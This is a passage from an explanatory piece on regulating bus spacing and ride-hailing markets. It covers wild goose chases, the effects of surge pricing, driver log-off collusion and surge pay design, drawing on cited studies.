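The trials compared the new system with the existing practice, which on route 66 meant not controlling the buses. The software also contained a simple backup rule, which held a bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap ahead, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not test the neural network against this rule. The gains could therefore have come from organised holding and extra supervisors rather than from the network. It is also unclear how long such gains last, because 11 of the 14 earlier trials that Rodriguez and colleagues list ran for four weeks or less.

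### Drivers, predictions and contracts

Many drivers in Chicago did not follow the instructions. On route 81, only 28 of 80 adjusted departures (35%) were within 45 seconds of the requested time. Drivers complied less often the further the requested time was from the timetable. Those who did not comply tended to leave closer to their scheduled time, even though the agency had told them it was suspending its punctuality rules for the trial. Some drivers worried that leaving late would cut into their breaks. On route 66, where a supervisor gave the instruction at the stop, compliance was 57%. On both routes, the drivers who did not comply had more seniority on average.

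Holding buses can still work when drivers don't always comply. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 2015 simulation in which holding kept 88% of its maximum benefit when every driver obeyed half the time at random. The benefit dropped sharply when some drivers never obeyed. An agency may therefore gain more by persuading a few drivers who persistently refuse than by raising average compliance a little.

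A rule can also affect how people drive. The San Sebastián tablets displayed an instruction to slow down when drivers were early, but only to proceed normally when they were late, which avoided urging them to rush. In Atlanta, drivers told Bartholdi and Eisenstein that they liked not having to check the clock and could concentrate on driving safely.

Rules that depend on the gap behind need good arrival predictions. In the Portland simulation, headways became more uneven as prediction errors grew under the self-coordinating rule and the one using two gaps. The rule using all the buses behind kept headways more even, but its holds became much longer. In San Sebastián, satellite-positioning failures left both the affected bus and the one behind without the data they needed, though few lasted more than 5 to 10 minutes.

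Passengers and contracts also limit the use of holding. *Robust Control for Regulating Frequent Bus Service* (van der Werff, van Oort and colleagues, 2019) cites research that found passengers and drivers on frequent services generally consider holds of more than a minute unacceptable. Every average hold in the Portland table is longer than that. Many operators' contracts also reward punctuality, so a company could lose money by keeping buses evenly spaced but off schedule. In the paper's simulation of a Dutch regional line, holding by headway did better than the timetable during disruptions but not on normal days, so an operator with few disruptions has little reason to switch.

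### Other ways to separate buses

Skipping stops lets a late bus catch up without needing slack on the rest of the route. But people waiting at a skipped stop must wait one headway longer, and passengers who wanted to get off there must walk or change buses. Argote Cabanero reports that agencies therefore use it mainly as a last resort, to separate buses that have already bunched. Limiting how many people may board is less disruptive for passengers already on the bus but hard to enforce at a crowded stop. In Chicago, supervisors turned eight very late buses around before the end of the line. Most then ran evenly spaced between the buses ahead and behind, but eight cases are too few to measure the benefit.

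Speed control spreads the delay along the road, where passengers notice it less, and leaves stops free for other buses. It works only where drivers can choose their speed, and it can make headways less regular. In the Almere simulation, allowing very low speeds raised the variation in headways to about 30% in one direction of both lines, roughly three times the level under timetable holding.

Traffic signals can help keep buses apart if they give priority to buses with a large gap ahead rather than to late buses, so that the second bus of a late pair doesn't get priority. Imran and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that regulates buses mainly by speed and uses signals and holding only when necessary.

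Where buses from many lines queue for the same berths, the aim is to regulate their combined flow, as the Guangzhou simulations suggested. There is some field evidence from San Sebastián that an operator can coordinate lines that share a road. On the shared stretch, the control rule there took account of buses on both lines and distinguished passengers who needed a particular line from those who could take either. At the last shared stop, the proportion of buses arriving less than a minute after the one ahead, on either line, fell from 10.5% to 5.5%. Fewer close arrivals should also shorten queues for berths, but that is an inference from the headways.

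## Why can a rush of ride requests cut the number of rides completed?

A bus picks up passengers along its route, but a ride-hailing driver has to travel to each rider before the trip can start. When few drivers are free, the nearest one is usually far away, and a long pickup keeps that driver from serving anyone else. A large enough rush can lead to a "wild goose chase", in which drivers spend so much time reaching riders that the same fleet completes fewer trips than it did before.

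The economist Richard Arnott described the wild goose chase in *Taxi Travel Should Be Subsidized* (1996). He treated it as a theoretical curiosity because he was looking for the best way to run a taxi market, and a wild goose chase leaves everyone worse off than another possible state of the same market. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) argues that it is a practical danger for companies such as Uber. In its model, if demand is high and the price is too low, the market has no better state to settle into. This result applies to first dispatch, which sends an idle driver as soon as a rider requests a trip, even if that driver is far away. A later version of the paper appeared in 2025 as *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*.

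### How many trips can a fleet complete?

Suppose L drivers are working and I of them are idle. The average pickup takes T minutes, the average ride takes another t minutes, and the fleet completes Q trips a minute. In a steady state, Q drivers set out for a pickup each minute and each spends T minutes on the way, so TQ drivers are heading to a rider at any moment. By the same reasoning, tQ drivers are carrying one. Together these groups make up the whole fleet:

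L = I + TQ + tQ

Let I(T) be the number of drivers who must be idle for pickups to average T minutes. Short pickups require many idle cars spread around the city, so I(T) falls as T rises. Solving for Q gives

Q = (L − I(T)) / (t + T)

Q is the number of busy drivers divided by the time each trip keeps a driver busy. Both grow as pickups get longer. While many drivers are idle, a longer pickup time means that far more of them are at work, so Q rises. Once nearly every driver is busy, that number can barely grow, but each extra minute of pickup still lengthens every trip, so Q falls.

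Suppose there are 100 drivers, rides last 15 minutes and I(T) = 250/T². T is squared because, if cars drive in straight lines at a constant speed, halving the average pickup time takes four times as many idle cars. Suppose also that the share of would-be riders willing to accept a pickup halves with every 10 minutes added to the pickup time. Each row of the table shows where the market settles for a given number of would-be riders.

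| Would-be riders a minute | Pickup time | Idle drivers | Driving to a pickup | Carrying a rider | Trips completed a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 min | 62.5 | 4.4 | 33.1 | 2.2 |
| 4.9 | 3 min | 27.8 | 12.0 | 60.2 | 4.0 |
| 6.4 | 5 min | 10.0 | 22.5 | 67.5 | 4.5 |
| 7.8 | 10 min | 2.5 | 39.0 | 58.5 | 3.9 |
| 11.4 | 20 min | 0.6 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 2.8 |

The fleet completes the most trips when pickups take about 4.8 minutes. If the number of would-be riders rises from 6.4 to 11.4 a minute, completed trips fall from 4.5 to 2.8 a minute. All 100 drivers are still working and almost none is idle, but 57 are driving to pick up a rider and only 43 are carrying one.

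The same fleet could complete 3.9 trips a minute with pickups taking just under 3 minutes instead of 10. Castillo and colleagues use the term "wild goose chase" only for the slower of two such states. They compare it to hypercongestion on roads, where so many cars enter that speeds collapse and fewer cars get through.

Taxis hailed on the street avoid the problem because driver and rider are already in the same place, so the TQ term disappears. Taxis ordered by telephone do have to drive to the caller, but Castillo and colleagues suggest that these taxis were so slow to arrive that only a few people used them, for trips such as going to the airport, and demand probably never rose high enough to cause the problem. In their model of pooled services such as UberPool, where a driver can collect a second rider on the way, the number of trips still falls once pickups become long enough.

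### Drivers who go home

So far the number of drivers has been constant, but drivers can log off when they earn too little. With 7.8 would-be riders a minute in the example, each driver completes 2.3 trips an hour. If ten drivers log off, pickups lengthen to about 13 minutes, the fleet completes 3.2 trips a minute, and the remaining drivers complete only 2.1 trips an hour each. This creates positive feedback, because the remaining drivers now earn less and more of them have a reason to log off.

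With 4.9 would-be riders a minute, the same departure instead raises the 90 remaining drivers from 2.4 trips an hour each to nearly 2.6, which encourages others to come back. Drivers respond to earnings in the same way in both cases, but their response stabilises the market when idle cars are plentiful and destabilises it when they are scarce.

During a wild goose chase, a price cut therefore reduces the number of completed trips, because it attracts more requests, which lengthen pickups. Drivers then make fewer trips and earn less on each. Castillo and colleagues prove that in this state a lower price reduces the number of trips, the number of working drivers and the platform's revenue. They also prove that a large enough price increase always ends the chase.

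If the fleet in the example shrinks by 20%, from 100 drivers to 80, the maximum number of trips it can complete falls by 22%. The drop in trips is slightly larger than the drop in drivers because the remaining cars are spread more thinly. Each extra driver or rider therefore makes the service better for others, which was Arnott's argument for subsidising taxis. Castillo and Mathur put the subsidy needed to correct for this effect at around $2 a trip (*Matching and Network Effects in Ride-Hailing*, 2023).

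A wild goose chase could outlast the rush that caused it if the market had two stable states, like the telephone network with detours. This is possible in the model, but Castillo and colleagues never found more than one equilibrium when they fitted it to Manhattan. This suggests that a chase there would end when demand fell, unlike a metastable failure in a computer service. However, their model describes only steady states, so it can't be used to predict how long the recovery would take.

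### Gaps between idle cars

The formula for Q also assumes that idle cars are evenly spread. *The Increasing Gap Dynamics in a General Spatial Matching Model* (Fielbaum, Cominetti and Correa, 2026) shows why they don't stay evenly spread. When a rider takes the nearest car, the gaps on either side of that car merge into one. This larger gap is more likely to contain the next rider, who then takes a car from its edge and widens it further. This is a second positive feedback loop, and it operates even if the number of idle cars never changes.

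Their simplest model puts the cars on a circle with a circumference of 1. If the gaps between neighbouring cars have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, the average distance from a random rider to the nearest car is

(ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + …) / 4

The squares appear for the same reason as in the formula for waiting at a bus stop. With four evenly spaced cars, the average distance is 0.0625. If a rider takes one of them and a new car appears in the middle of a gap on the far side, the gaps become 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. There are still four cars, but the average distance rises to 0.086, more than a third higher.

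Fielbaum and colleagues prove that even cars placed at random on a circle tend to become more unevenly spaced with each match. Choosing each match optimally instead of always sending the nearest car doesn't stop this, because the best choice is always the first car on one side of the rider or the other, so long gaps still tend to widen. In simulations of ride-hailing with data from Manhattan, the widening gaps led to wild goose chases, in which cars spend much of their time driving to distant riders. A platform could counter this by moving idle cars into the gaps, which is easier if it controls the cars than if independent drivers decide where to wait.

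### Uber's records from Manhattan

A fleet is in a wild goose chase if keeping one more driver idle would increase the number of trips it completes. In the example, when pickups take 10 minutes, raising the number of idle drivers from 2.5 to 3.5 would shorten pickups to 8.5 minutes and raise completed trips from 3.9 to 4.1 a minute.

More generally, let ε be the percentage by which pickup time falls when the number of idle drivers grows by 1%. One more idle driver then shortens each pickup by εT/I minutes. With Q pickups a minute, this frees εTQ/I drivers, which is more than the one driver held back if

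I / (TQ) < ε

Castillo and colleagues use "slack" for the ratio on the left, the number of idle drivers divided by the number driving to a pickup, rather than for spare capacity in general. They estimated ε at between 0.25 and 0.5 (the worked example uses 0.5) from Uber's data on how long cars take to reach riders in Manhattan, so they predicted that service would deteriorate suddenly when slack fell to somewhere in that range.

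The test used data on UberX and UberPool trips in Manhattan between December 2016 and February 2017, grouped into half-hours. Slack was below 0.5 in 11.4% of the half-hours and below 0.25 in 1.36%. Among half-hours with similar numbers of drivers, completed trips first rose with the estimated pickup time, then fell once it exceeded about 5 minutes. The fall was clearest when few drivers were working, while at the busiest times completed trips only leveled off.

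When idle drivers were plentiful, 10 to 15% of requested trips were not completed. That share rose faster as slack neared 0.5, mostly because riders cancelled after being matched to a distant car. Estimated pickup times also jumped, and more people who opened the app found no driver nearby. Even then, few requests went unmatched, mainly because the app warned people when no car was available. Driver cancellations rose only a little, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to Uber's incentives against them.

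Pickups are bound to take longer when few drivers are idle, so longer waits alone are weak evidence. The sudden change near a threshold calculated separately from travel times and the fall in completed trips are more convincing. But the half-hours with low slack may also have differed in other ways, such as the weather. Surge pricing was active throughout, so the records show the market only at the edge of a wild goose chase, and the collapse beyond that edge comes from the model.

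Knoepfle worked at Uber, and the data were Uber's. The company has a commercial interest in defending surge pricing, so an independent replication with another platform's data would be valuable. Still, *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* reports that surge prices rose steeply only when slack fell below about 0.3, although service had already begun to deteriorate near 0.5, so Uber may have been reacting too late.

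Wild goose chases don't seem to be normal in these markets. According to Castillo's October 2020 draft of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, drivers in central Houston in spring 2017 spent 33.5% of their time available, 20.6% on their way to a rider and 45.9% carrying one. That gives an average slack of 1.6, several times the threshold, though shortages could still occur at particular times and places.

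### When surge pricing failed on New Year's Eve

*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, describes what happened when a technical fault switched off surge pricing across New York City during a rush of requests, from 1:24 to 1:50 a.m. on 1 January 2015. Fares fell from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate. Riders quickly took the available cars, expected waits rose sharply, and the share of requests that ended in a trip fell steeply.

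The comparison case is the end of a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in March 2015. The number of people opening the app there rose to four times its normal level, and surge pricing raised fares to as much as 1.8 times the standard. The number of drivers in the area rose to up to twice its earlier level, the average wait was 2.6 minutes, and the share of requests completed didn't change.

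The fault occurred at random in the middle of a rush, which makes it a better test than comparing busy and quiet nights. But an ordinary shortage would also have lowered the share of requests completed, because cheap rides attract more requests. A lower share is therefore not enough to show a wild goose chase, in which the number of trips falls because drivers are tied up in long pickups. The fault also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working, so the effect of long pickups can't be separated from the effect of drivers going home. Two of the three authors worked for Uber.

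### One high price or many changing ones

Surge pricing raises the fare when too few drivers are idle, which discourages some riders and attracts more drivers. A platform could also charge one price all week, high enough to prevent wild goose chases even at the busiest hour.

The second option is expensive because setting the price too low does much more harm than setting it too high. In the calibrated model of Castillo and colleagues, a price 30% above the best one reduces welfare, the combined benefit to riders, drivers and the platform, by less than 4%. A price 30% below it reduces welfare by 41%. A platform that can set only one price therefore has to set it for the peak. Castillo and colleagues calculated the best price for each hour of the week between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. The best single price was at the 92nd percentile of these hourly prices and was higher than the hourly price in all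 but seven of those hours.

A simpler version of the calculation compares one busy hour, 6 to 7 p.m., with one quiet hour before noon. Replacing a single price with a separate price for each hour raises the evening fare by 3% and cuts the morning fare by 38%. If the platform charged the average of the two separate prices in both hours, welfare would fall by 17%, compared with 0.3% for taxis hailed on the street.

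These figures are the basis for the claim that surge pricing makes most rides cheaper. They depend on the assumption that a company without surge pricing would choose the high price. If it kept its ordinary fare instead, riders would pay less, but wild goose chases would occur at busy times.

Raising fares can also leave riders worse off, even when it shortens their waits. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied general fare increases by Uber. Drivers earned more per hour at first and began to work longer hours. Riders waited less, but the shorter waits probably didn't make up for the higher fares.

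### Refusing trips or making riders wait

A platform can prevent wild goose chases without changing the price by refusing some requests. In the worked example with 11.4 would-be riders a minute, about 8 would request a ride if pickups took 5 minutes. By refusing 3.5 of those requests (44%), the platform could keep pickups at 5 minutes and complete 4.5 trips a minute instead of 2.8, an increase of 58%. The telephone network's ban on detours over nearly full links works similarly.

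Refusing requests at random is the crudest method, because some of the people refused need a ride badly while others who get one could easily have taken the subway. A price increase would remove the riders least willing to pay, though willingness to pay depends on income as well as need.

A maximum dispatch distance is better targeted because it rejects the trips that would tie up a driver longest. Uber already had a limit of around 20 minutes, but used it only to prevent extreme matches and didn't tighten it when drivers were scarce. Castillo and colleagues argue that a tight limit would undermine Uber's promise that a ride is always available at some price.

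The right limit depends on how many drivers are free. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) proposes recalculating the limit whenever a customer requests a ride or a driver becomes available, using the average supply of drivers over the previous hour. In the paper's model, this adjustment leaves the market with only one equilibrium. In simulations where customers gave up after an average of 10 minutes without a match, the adjustment performed close to the best case tested.

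The platform can make a distant rider wait until a driver becomes free nearby, instead of refusing the request. The driver then spends less time on the pickup, but the rider doesn't know when a car will come and may open a competitor's app. Product leaders at Uber told Castillo and colleagues that they wanted to keep showing riders an approaching car immediately. But DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing platform, stopped using surge pricing and adopted queues, according to Castillo's October 2020 draft.

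Platforms can also improve the matches themselves:

- They can assign a rider to a driver who is about to finish a trip nearby, which has the same effect as adding idle cars.
- They can exchange cars between riders after the first match. Ouyang and Yang (2023), in *Measurement and mitigation of the “wild goose chase” phenomenon in taxi services*, found that such swaps worked well in simulations. In practice, a rider who expected to wait ten minutes may not be ready when a closer car arrives after three.
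- They can consider where the driver will be needed next, instead of always choosing the nearest one. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023), which describes matching at Lyft, names wild goose chases among the risks that make this foresight necessary.

Castillo and colleagues conclude in the 2025 version of their paper that some changes to matching can avoid wild goose chases, but that surge pricing performs better. Their 2017 comparison was informal and gave a lot of weight to what Uber considered acceptable. Their steady-state model leaves out any shortages that price changes might cause.

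### Who gains from surge pricing?

Preventing wild goose chases doesn't benefit everyone equally. In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) used Uber's data to compare surge pricing with a uniform price that Uber would set. The next table gives the paper's estimates of surge pricing's effects as a share of gross revenue, along with those from Castillo's January and October 2020 drafts.

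| Version | Total welfare | Riders | Drivers | Uber's current profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | +3.53% | +6.97% | −1.97% | −1.42% |
| October 2020 | +1.59% | +5.25% | −1.81% | −1.77% |
| Published 2025 | +2.15% | +3.57% | −0.98% | −0.50% |

The estimates changed considerably as Castillo revised the model, but riders gained and drivers lost in every version. The published total is about 25 cents a trip, based on the fares in the drafts.

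The October draft gives three reasons for the difference between riders and drivers. First, surge pricing saves time for both, but people who request rides are often in a hurry and value those minutes more than drivers do. Second, surge pricing directs scarce rides to the riders willing to pay most, whereas uniform pricing gives them to whoever is near a car. Third, surge pricing lets Uber charge less on average, which transfers money from drivers to riders. Uber also gives up some current profit, which may make sense if satisfied riders keep using the app.

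Castillo found that riders at all income levels benefited. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women. According to the October draft, drivers who mainly worked at busy times could gain, because the losses came from lower fares in quiet periods. Drivers' hourly earnings after costs were only slightly above the minimum wage, according to the same draft, so even a small loss could matter to them.

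The drafts used about half a million trips in central Houston, where Uber then had no ride-hailing competitor. Hall (2026) notes in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* that in many cities, drivers work for several platforms and riders can easily switch. Castillo's model can't show how competition would change the results.

Evidence from another Texas city conflicts with the finding about drivers. Al-Chanati and Iyer (2021), in *What Drives the Efficiency in Ridesharing Markets?*, studied RideAustin, a non-profit platform that became one of the two largest in Austin after Uber and Lyft left in 2016. They estimate that surge pricing greatly benefited both riders and drivers, mainly late at night, when higher fares led drivers to work. Without it, riders' benefits would fall by 65% at night but rise by 4% in the afternoon. Two earlier studies that Castillo cites, one theoretical and one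 using DiDi data, also found that drivers benefit.

Differences between the platforms and the studies could explain part of the disagreement. RideAustin kept only 99 cents of each fare, so almost all of a surge went to the driver, while Uber took a percentage. Castillo could see people who opened the app and left without requesting a ride, but Al-Chanati and Iyer had records only of completed matches and had to infer the rest. Castillo also assumes that without surge pricing, Uber would charge a uniform price above the ordinary fare, which is part of why drivers lose from surge pricing in that analysis. They would lose less, or might gain, if the alternative were the ordinary fare all day.

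Al-Chanati and Iyer also tested surge pricing that could drop below the standard fare where demand was low. In their simulations, the discounts brought in more riders, drivers spent less time without a passenger, and both groups were better off than under a system that could only raise prices.

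## When does surge pricing itself cause shortages or price swings?

Surge pricing can prevent wild goose chases, but the models used to argue for it assume that the price has already settled. On a real platform the price keeps changing, and drivers who watch it can withhold their cars to push it up, chase a surge that ends before they arrive, or turn down a trip in the hope of a better one. Riders may then find no car even when there are enough drivers nearby.

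### Drivers who log off together

In 2019, ABC News reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport in Washington switched off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. With no cars available, the software raised the fare, and the drivers came back online to collect it. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes that report and forum posts in which drivers in London and Los Angeles recommend the same tactic.

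Whether logging off pays depends on what the other drivers do. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, analyse the simplest case, with two drivers and an average of D customers, where D lies between 1 and 2. If S drivers are online and D is greater than S, the fare is

base fare + maximum surge × (D − S)/D

If one driver goes offline, the other is guaranteed a customer at a higher fare, and the offline driver gets only the remaining demand. If both go offline, the surge reaches its maximum, and they switch their apps back on and share the customers before the price falls. The table gives each driver's average earnings for a base fare of $10, assuming customers accept any price.

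| Average customers | Maximum surge | Both online | Offline alone | Online alone | Both offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $5 | $6.00 | $2.17 | $10.83 | $9.00 |
| 1.2 | $10 | $6.00 | $2.33 | $11.67 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 | $10 | $9.00 | $11.56 | $14.44 | $18.00 |

In the first row, both drivers would earn more if both logged off, but each earns more by staying online whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both stay online and no shortage occurs. In the second row, each driver does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. In the third, each driver earns more by logging off whatever the other does. Coordinated log-offs are therefore most likely when there is a customer for almost every driver and the surge can go high.

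Logging off is riskier for drivers if customers give up when the fare rises, but a cap on the surge can then make it profitable. Suppose there are two drivers and an average of two customers, and each $10 added to the fare drives away 30% of the customers. Each driver earns $10 if both stay online. If the surge can reach $30, both drivers lose by logging off, because 90% of the customers leave and each driver makes only $4. If the surge is capped at $5, logging off earns them $12.75 each, and neither would make more by staying online while the other logs off.

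Uber capped the surge at Reagan National after the press reports. In the price records that Schröder and colleagues collected in mid-2019, the evening fare still surged repeatedly, each time to the same level.

### What prices at 137 locations can prove

To look for the same pattern elsewhere, Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber fare estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas, with several days of data for each. They calculated the ordinary cost of each trip from Uber's rates per mile and minute, and treated the rest of the fare as surge.

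They then separated slow price changes from fast ones. Ordinary costs drift as traffic builds up and clears, while a surge can appear within a minute. For each route, they fitted two bell curves to the minute-by-minute price changes, a narrow one for the drift and a wide one for the surges. The width of the wide curve measures how strong the surges are, and its share of the data measures how often the surge fee changes.

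Only a minority of the 137 locations examined looked suspicious. Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surge activity, and San Francisco had strong but rare surges. Surges at Reagan National Airport were strong and frequent, and routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and New York had similar patterns.

At Reagan National, the surge fee between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m. had no apparent correlation with demand, which Schröder and colleagues estimated from the number of seats on arriving planes. This held even after they allowed for the time passengers take to leave the airport. The result is evidence against another possible explanation for frequent surges, that they follow bursts of demand.

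The method can't establish intent, because fares alone don't show how many drivers were online or why. Drivers might have gone offline separately, each waiting for a better fare, or the pricing rule alone might have made fares oscillate. Yu and colleagues cite work by Freund and van Ryzin in which switching between one high and one low price makes the number of available drivers rise and fall even if they don't act strategically. Schröder and colleagues accept that their data don't prove all these surges were artificial. At Reagan National, the evidence of intent came from reporters who talked to drivers.

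### Do drivers gain from price cycles?

In the two-driver game, drivers who log off together collect the full surge before the price falls. In Yu and colleagues' model, the price instead falls gradually once drivers return, while new riders and drivers keep arriving. Drivers log off when the price drops to a lower threshold and return when it reaches an upper one. This cycle can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning no driver gains by deviating alone. A driver who returned early would be the only one in the area and would face very long pickups.

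Yu and colleagues prove that in a dense enough market, every stable cycle leaves drivers worse off in total than a steady price would. In one of their examples, converted to dollars, the most that riders will pay above the driver's costs is spread evenly between $0 and $10. The best steady price is $8. If drivers log off at $3 and return at $9, nobody can get a ride for half of each cycle. The market still completes as many trips per cycle as it would at a steady $8, but more of them happen when the price is low, so the average price is only about $5.25. Drivers also lose time waiting for the price to climb.

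They propose a price floor as a remedy. As a rule of thumb, stable cycles disappear if the price can't fall below the level at which demand would be twice as high as at the best steady price, which is $6 in the example. But when there really are too many idle drivers, a floor stops the platform from cutting the price far enough to put them to work quickly. Tripathy, Bai and Heese, in *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms*, consider having the platform pay drivers a bonus that removes the incentive to collude. Both remedies come from models, and neither paper tests them in a market.

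### Surges that end before drivers arrive

Drivers who respond honestly to a surge can also destabilise the market, because they need time to reach the surge area. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015), in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, measured how long surges last. They used a program to imitate 43 copies of Uber's passenger app spread across midtown Manhattan, and then downtown San Francisco, for two weeks each, and recorded prices and nearby cars every five seconds. In a test on replayed New York taxi records, their method found 97% of the cars.

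Uber divided each city into areas and recalculated each area's price every five minutes, apparently from supply, demand and waiting times over the previous five minutes. Excluding brief glitches caused by a software bug, about 40% of surges lasted five minutes and another 20% lasted ten. Fewer than 10% lasted more than 20 minutes. Even with their detailed data, Chen and colleagues could not reliably predict the next price from the current one.

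Suppose ride requests exceed the available cars in one area between 6:00 and 6:05. The price rises at 6:05, and a driver ten minutes away who sets out at once arrives at 6:15. About 60% of surges end within ten minutes, so the surge is often over by then. If many drivers make the same trip, the area ends up with too many cars and the places they left have too few. This would be delayed correction, with travel time as the delay. It is inferred from how long surges last, because the audit could not follow individual drivers.

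The audit by Chen and colleagues counted cars entering and leaving each area, and compared periods when one area's surge multiplier was at least 0.2 above its neighbours' with periods when all were equal. The share of cars that had just come online was only 3.7% higher on average in the surging area. In five of the six areas, more cars than usual drove away. The share driving in rose in three areas and fell in the other three.

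Bookings fell in all six, so the cars that left had probably lost their customers. Some riders may have waited because they knew that a surge often ends within five minutes. If enough riders waited, they would all request cars when the price dropped and could set off the next surge, but the audit did not test this.

Uber rejected the findings, calling the data "extremely limited" and saying that its own analysis showed surges attracting drivers, according to Gizmodo's *Uber's Surge Pricing May Not Lead to a Surge in Drivers*. A later study of Uber data by Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) also found that drivers move towards higher surge prices. The results are compatible if drivers respond, but often too late or in small numbers. Drivers can also plan for some surges, such as the one after the Madison Square Garden concert. The price records that Schröder and colleagues collected in 2019 are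 newer than the audit, but they contain no driver positions.

### Smoother prices, fixed fares and hidden maps

Chen and colleagues suggested smoothing the price with a moving average, so that drivers would have time to respond and riders less reason to wait. They did not test it. A smoothed price reacts later to a real shortage, and it could also prolong coordinated log-offs. In the model of Yu and colleagues, the length of a cycle is

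(upper threshold − lower threshold) × (1/r + 1/f)

where r and f are the fastest rates at which the price may rise and fall. Halving both rates makes the cycle twice as long if drivers keep the same thresholds.

A platform can also fix the fare when a rider requests the trip, which protects the rider from later changes. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) describes this as existing practice at Uber, where the rider's fare and the driver's pay are calculated separately. The platform then bears the risk that the two don't match. A fixed fare doesn't help a driver still on the way to a surge, because the driver has no trip yet.

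Hiding the surge map from drivers would remove the signal they chase, but also a reason to go where cars are scarce. It might not work, since drivers often had the passenger app open too, according to Chen and colleagues. None of these studies tested a hidden map in a running service.

### Prices that send drivers the wrong way

A platform that anticipates how drivers will move can deliberately create shortages. *Surge Pricing and Its Spatial Supply Response* (Besbes, Castro and Lobel, 2021) models a city as a line with a sudden jump in demand at its centre. The number of drivers is fixed, and each driver goes wherever earnings are best after accounting for travel costs and competition from other drivers.

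If the platform raises the price only at the centre, some nearby drivers come in and the others stay where they are. The prices that maximise revenue attract drivers from farther out by making other places worse for them. Some distance from the centre, the platform sets the price so high that nobody requests a ride, so the drivers there have to leave. Those at the outer edge of this zone might prefer to drive away from the centre, so the platform also shuts down demand just beyond them. The drivers from that second zone move outwards and crowd the next area, which makes it unattractive to the drivers the platform wants at the centre.

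In one numerical example, 19% more drivers reach the centre than when only the central price changes. They come from up to 46% of the way to the edge of the city, compared with 38% when only the central price changes. Between 46% and 57% of the way out, drivers move away from the centre or are crowded by those who do. In some of the cases Besbes and colleagues calculated, revenue rose by more than 10% across the part of the city where the two policies differ. Riders in the zones without service lose out, because no driver will come at a price they accept.

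Changing the price only where demand has jumped would avoid the outward movement, but fewer drivers would reach the centre and the platform would earn less. This comparison comes only from the model. The 2015 audit doesn't confirm it, because in the audit cars left the surging area itself, while in the model they leave the places around it.

### Multiplied fares and added bonuses

Drivers can also choose among trips. Garg and Nazerzadeh show that if conditions never changed, a driver paid in proportion to trip length would have no reason to decline any request. But when surges come and go, multiplying fares during a surge makes it profitable for drivers to decline short trips during the surge and long trips outside it. A short surge trip may end just after the surge does, while a long one keeps earning the higher rate. A long trip outside a surge may make the driver miss the next surge.

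Suppose drivers normally earn 50 cents a minute, and a surge either doubles this or adds $10 to each trip. If trips of 10 and 30 minutes are equally common, both methods add an average of $10 per trip. The table shows earnings over half an hour for a driver who never waits between trips.

| | Surge ends after 10 minutes: short trip first | Surge ends after 10 minutes: one long trip | Surge lasts 30 minutes: three short trips | Surge lasts 30 minutes: one long trip |
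|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled fare | $20 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $10 added | $25 | $25 | $45 | $25 |

During a brief surge, doubling the fare rewards drivers who hold out for a long trip, and adding a bonus instead removes that reward. During a long surge, doubling the fare makes short and long trips equally attractive, while a bonus makes short trips too attractive. Garg and Nazerzadeh reach the same conclusion in their full model and argue that most real surges are brief.

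The pay that makes drivers willing to accept every surge trip has the form

pay = m·τ + z·q(τ)

where τ is the length of the trip, m and z are constants, and q(τ) is the probability that the surge is off when the trip ends. If surges last 15 minutes on average and come an hour apart, q is 45% for a 10-minute trip, 73% for 30 minutes and 79% for an hour. For all but the shortest trips, the second term is therefore close to a fixed bonus. Ordinary periods are harder to correct. If surges pay far more than ordinary trips, no pay formula for ordinary periods makes drivers accept everything, because they do better by keeping themselves free.

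Garg and Nazerzadeh also used records of 503,383 trips on RideAustin, which multiplied fares during surges. They compared each driver who accepted a trip with another free driver nearby, adding up what each earned over the next 90 minutes. As the multiplier rose, only long trips became more valuable. At high multipliers, drivers would often have earned more by declining a short trip. When they recalculated the same trips with an added bonus, short trips were worth about $15 an hour more during high surges.

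That test used real trips but simulated pay, and it assumed that drivers would not change their behaviour. Uber has since moved from multiplied to added surges, a design this research informed, but the paper does not compare how many trips drivers declined before and after the change. Nazerzadeh was working at Uber, so an outside test would be useful too.

### Platform pricing since 2025

Outside testing has also become harder. In June 2026, Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft use algorithms to charge customers very different prices for the same ride. When Chen and colleagues calibrated their method, all 43 accounts got the same surge multiplier if they were in the same place. If prices now differ between customers, an auditor who sees a fare rise can't tell whether cars are scarce or the algorithm raised the price only for that account.

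The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, requires platforms to tell workers, including drivers, the main parameters of their automated decisions and how workers' behaviour affects those decisions. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, point out that in the models of coordinated log-offs, drivers can manipulate the price because they know the rule that sets it.

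Their own experiment tested offers to pay idle drivers to move to another zone, not surge prices. They simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each a language model told to maximise its own income. After the drivers learned the rules, the share of offers they declined fell from about 80% to 25%. Disclosing the rules cut the platform's profit by 3.7% when it sent cars to wherever it had just lost requests, but didn't change profit when it relied on demand forecasts. The simulated drivers had no memory of earlier decisions, so the experiment can't show whether drivers using such software would learn to log off together.

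## Why do load balancers crowd the same server?

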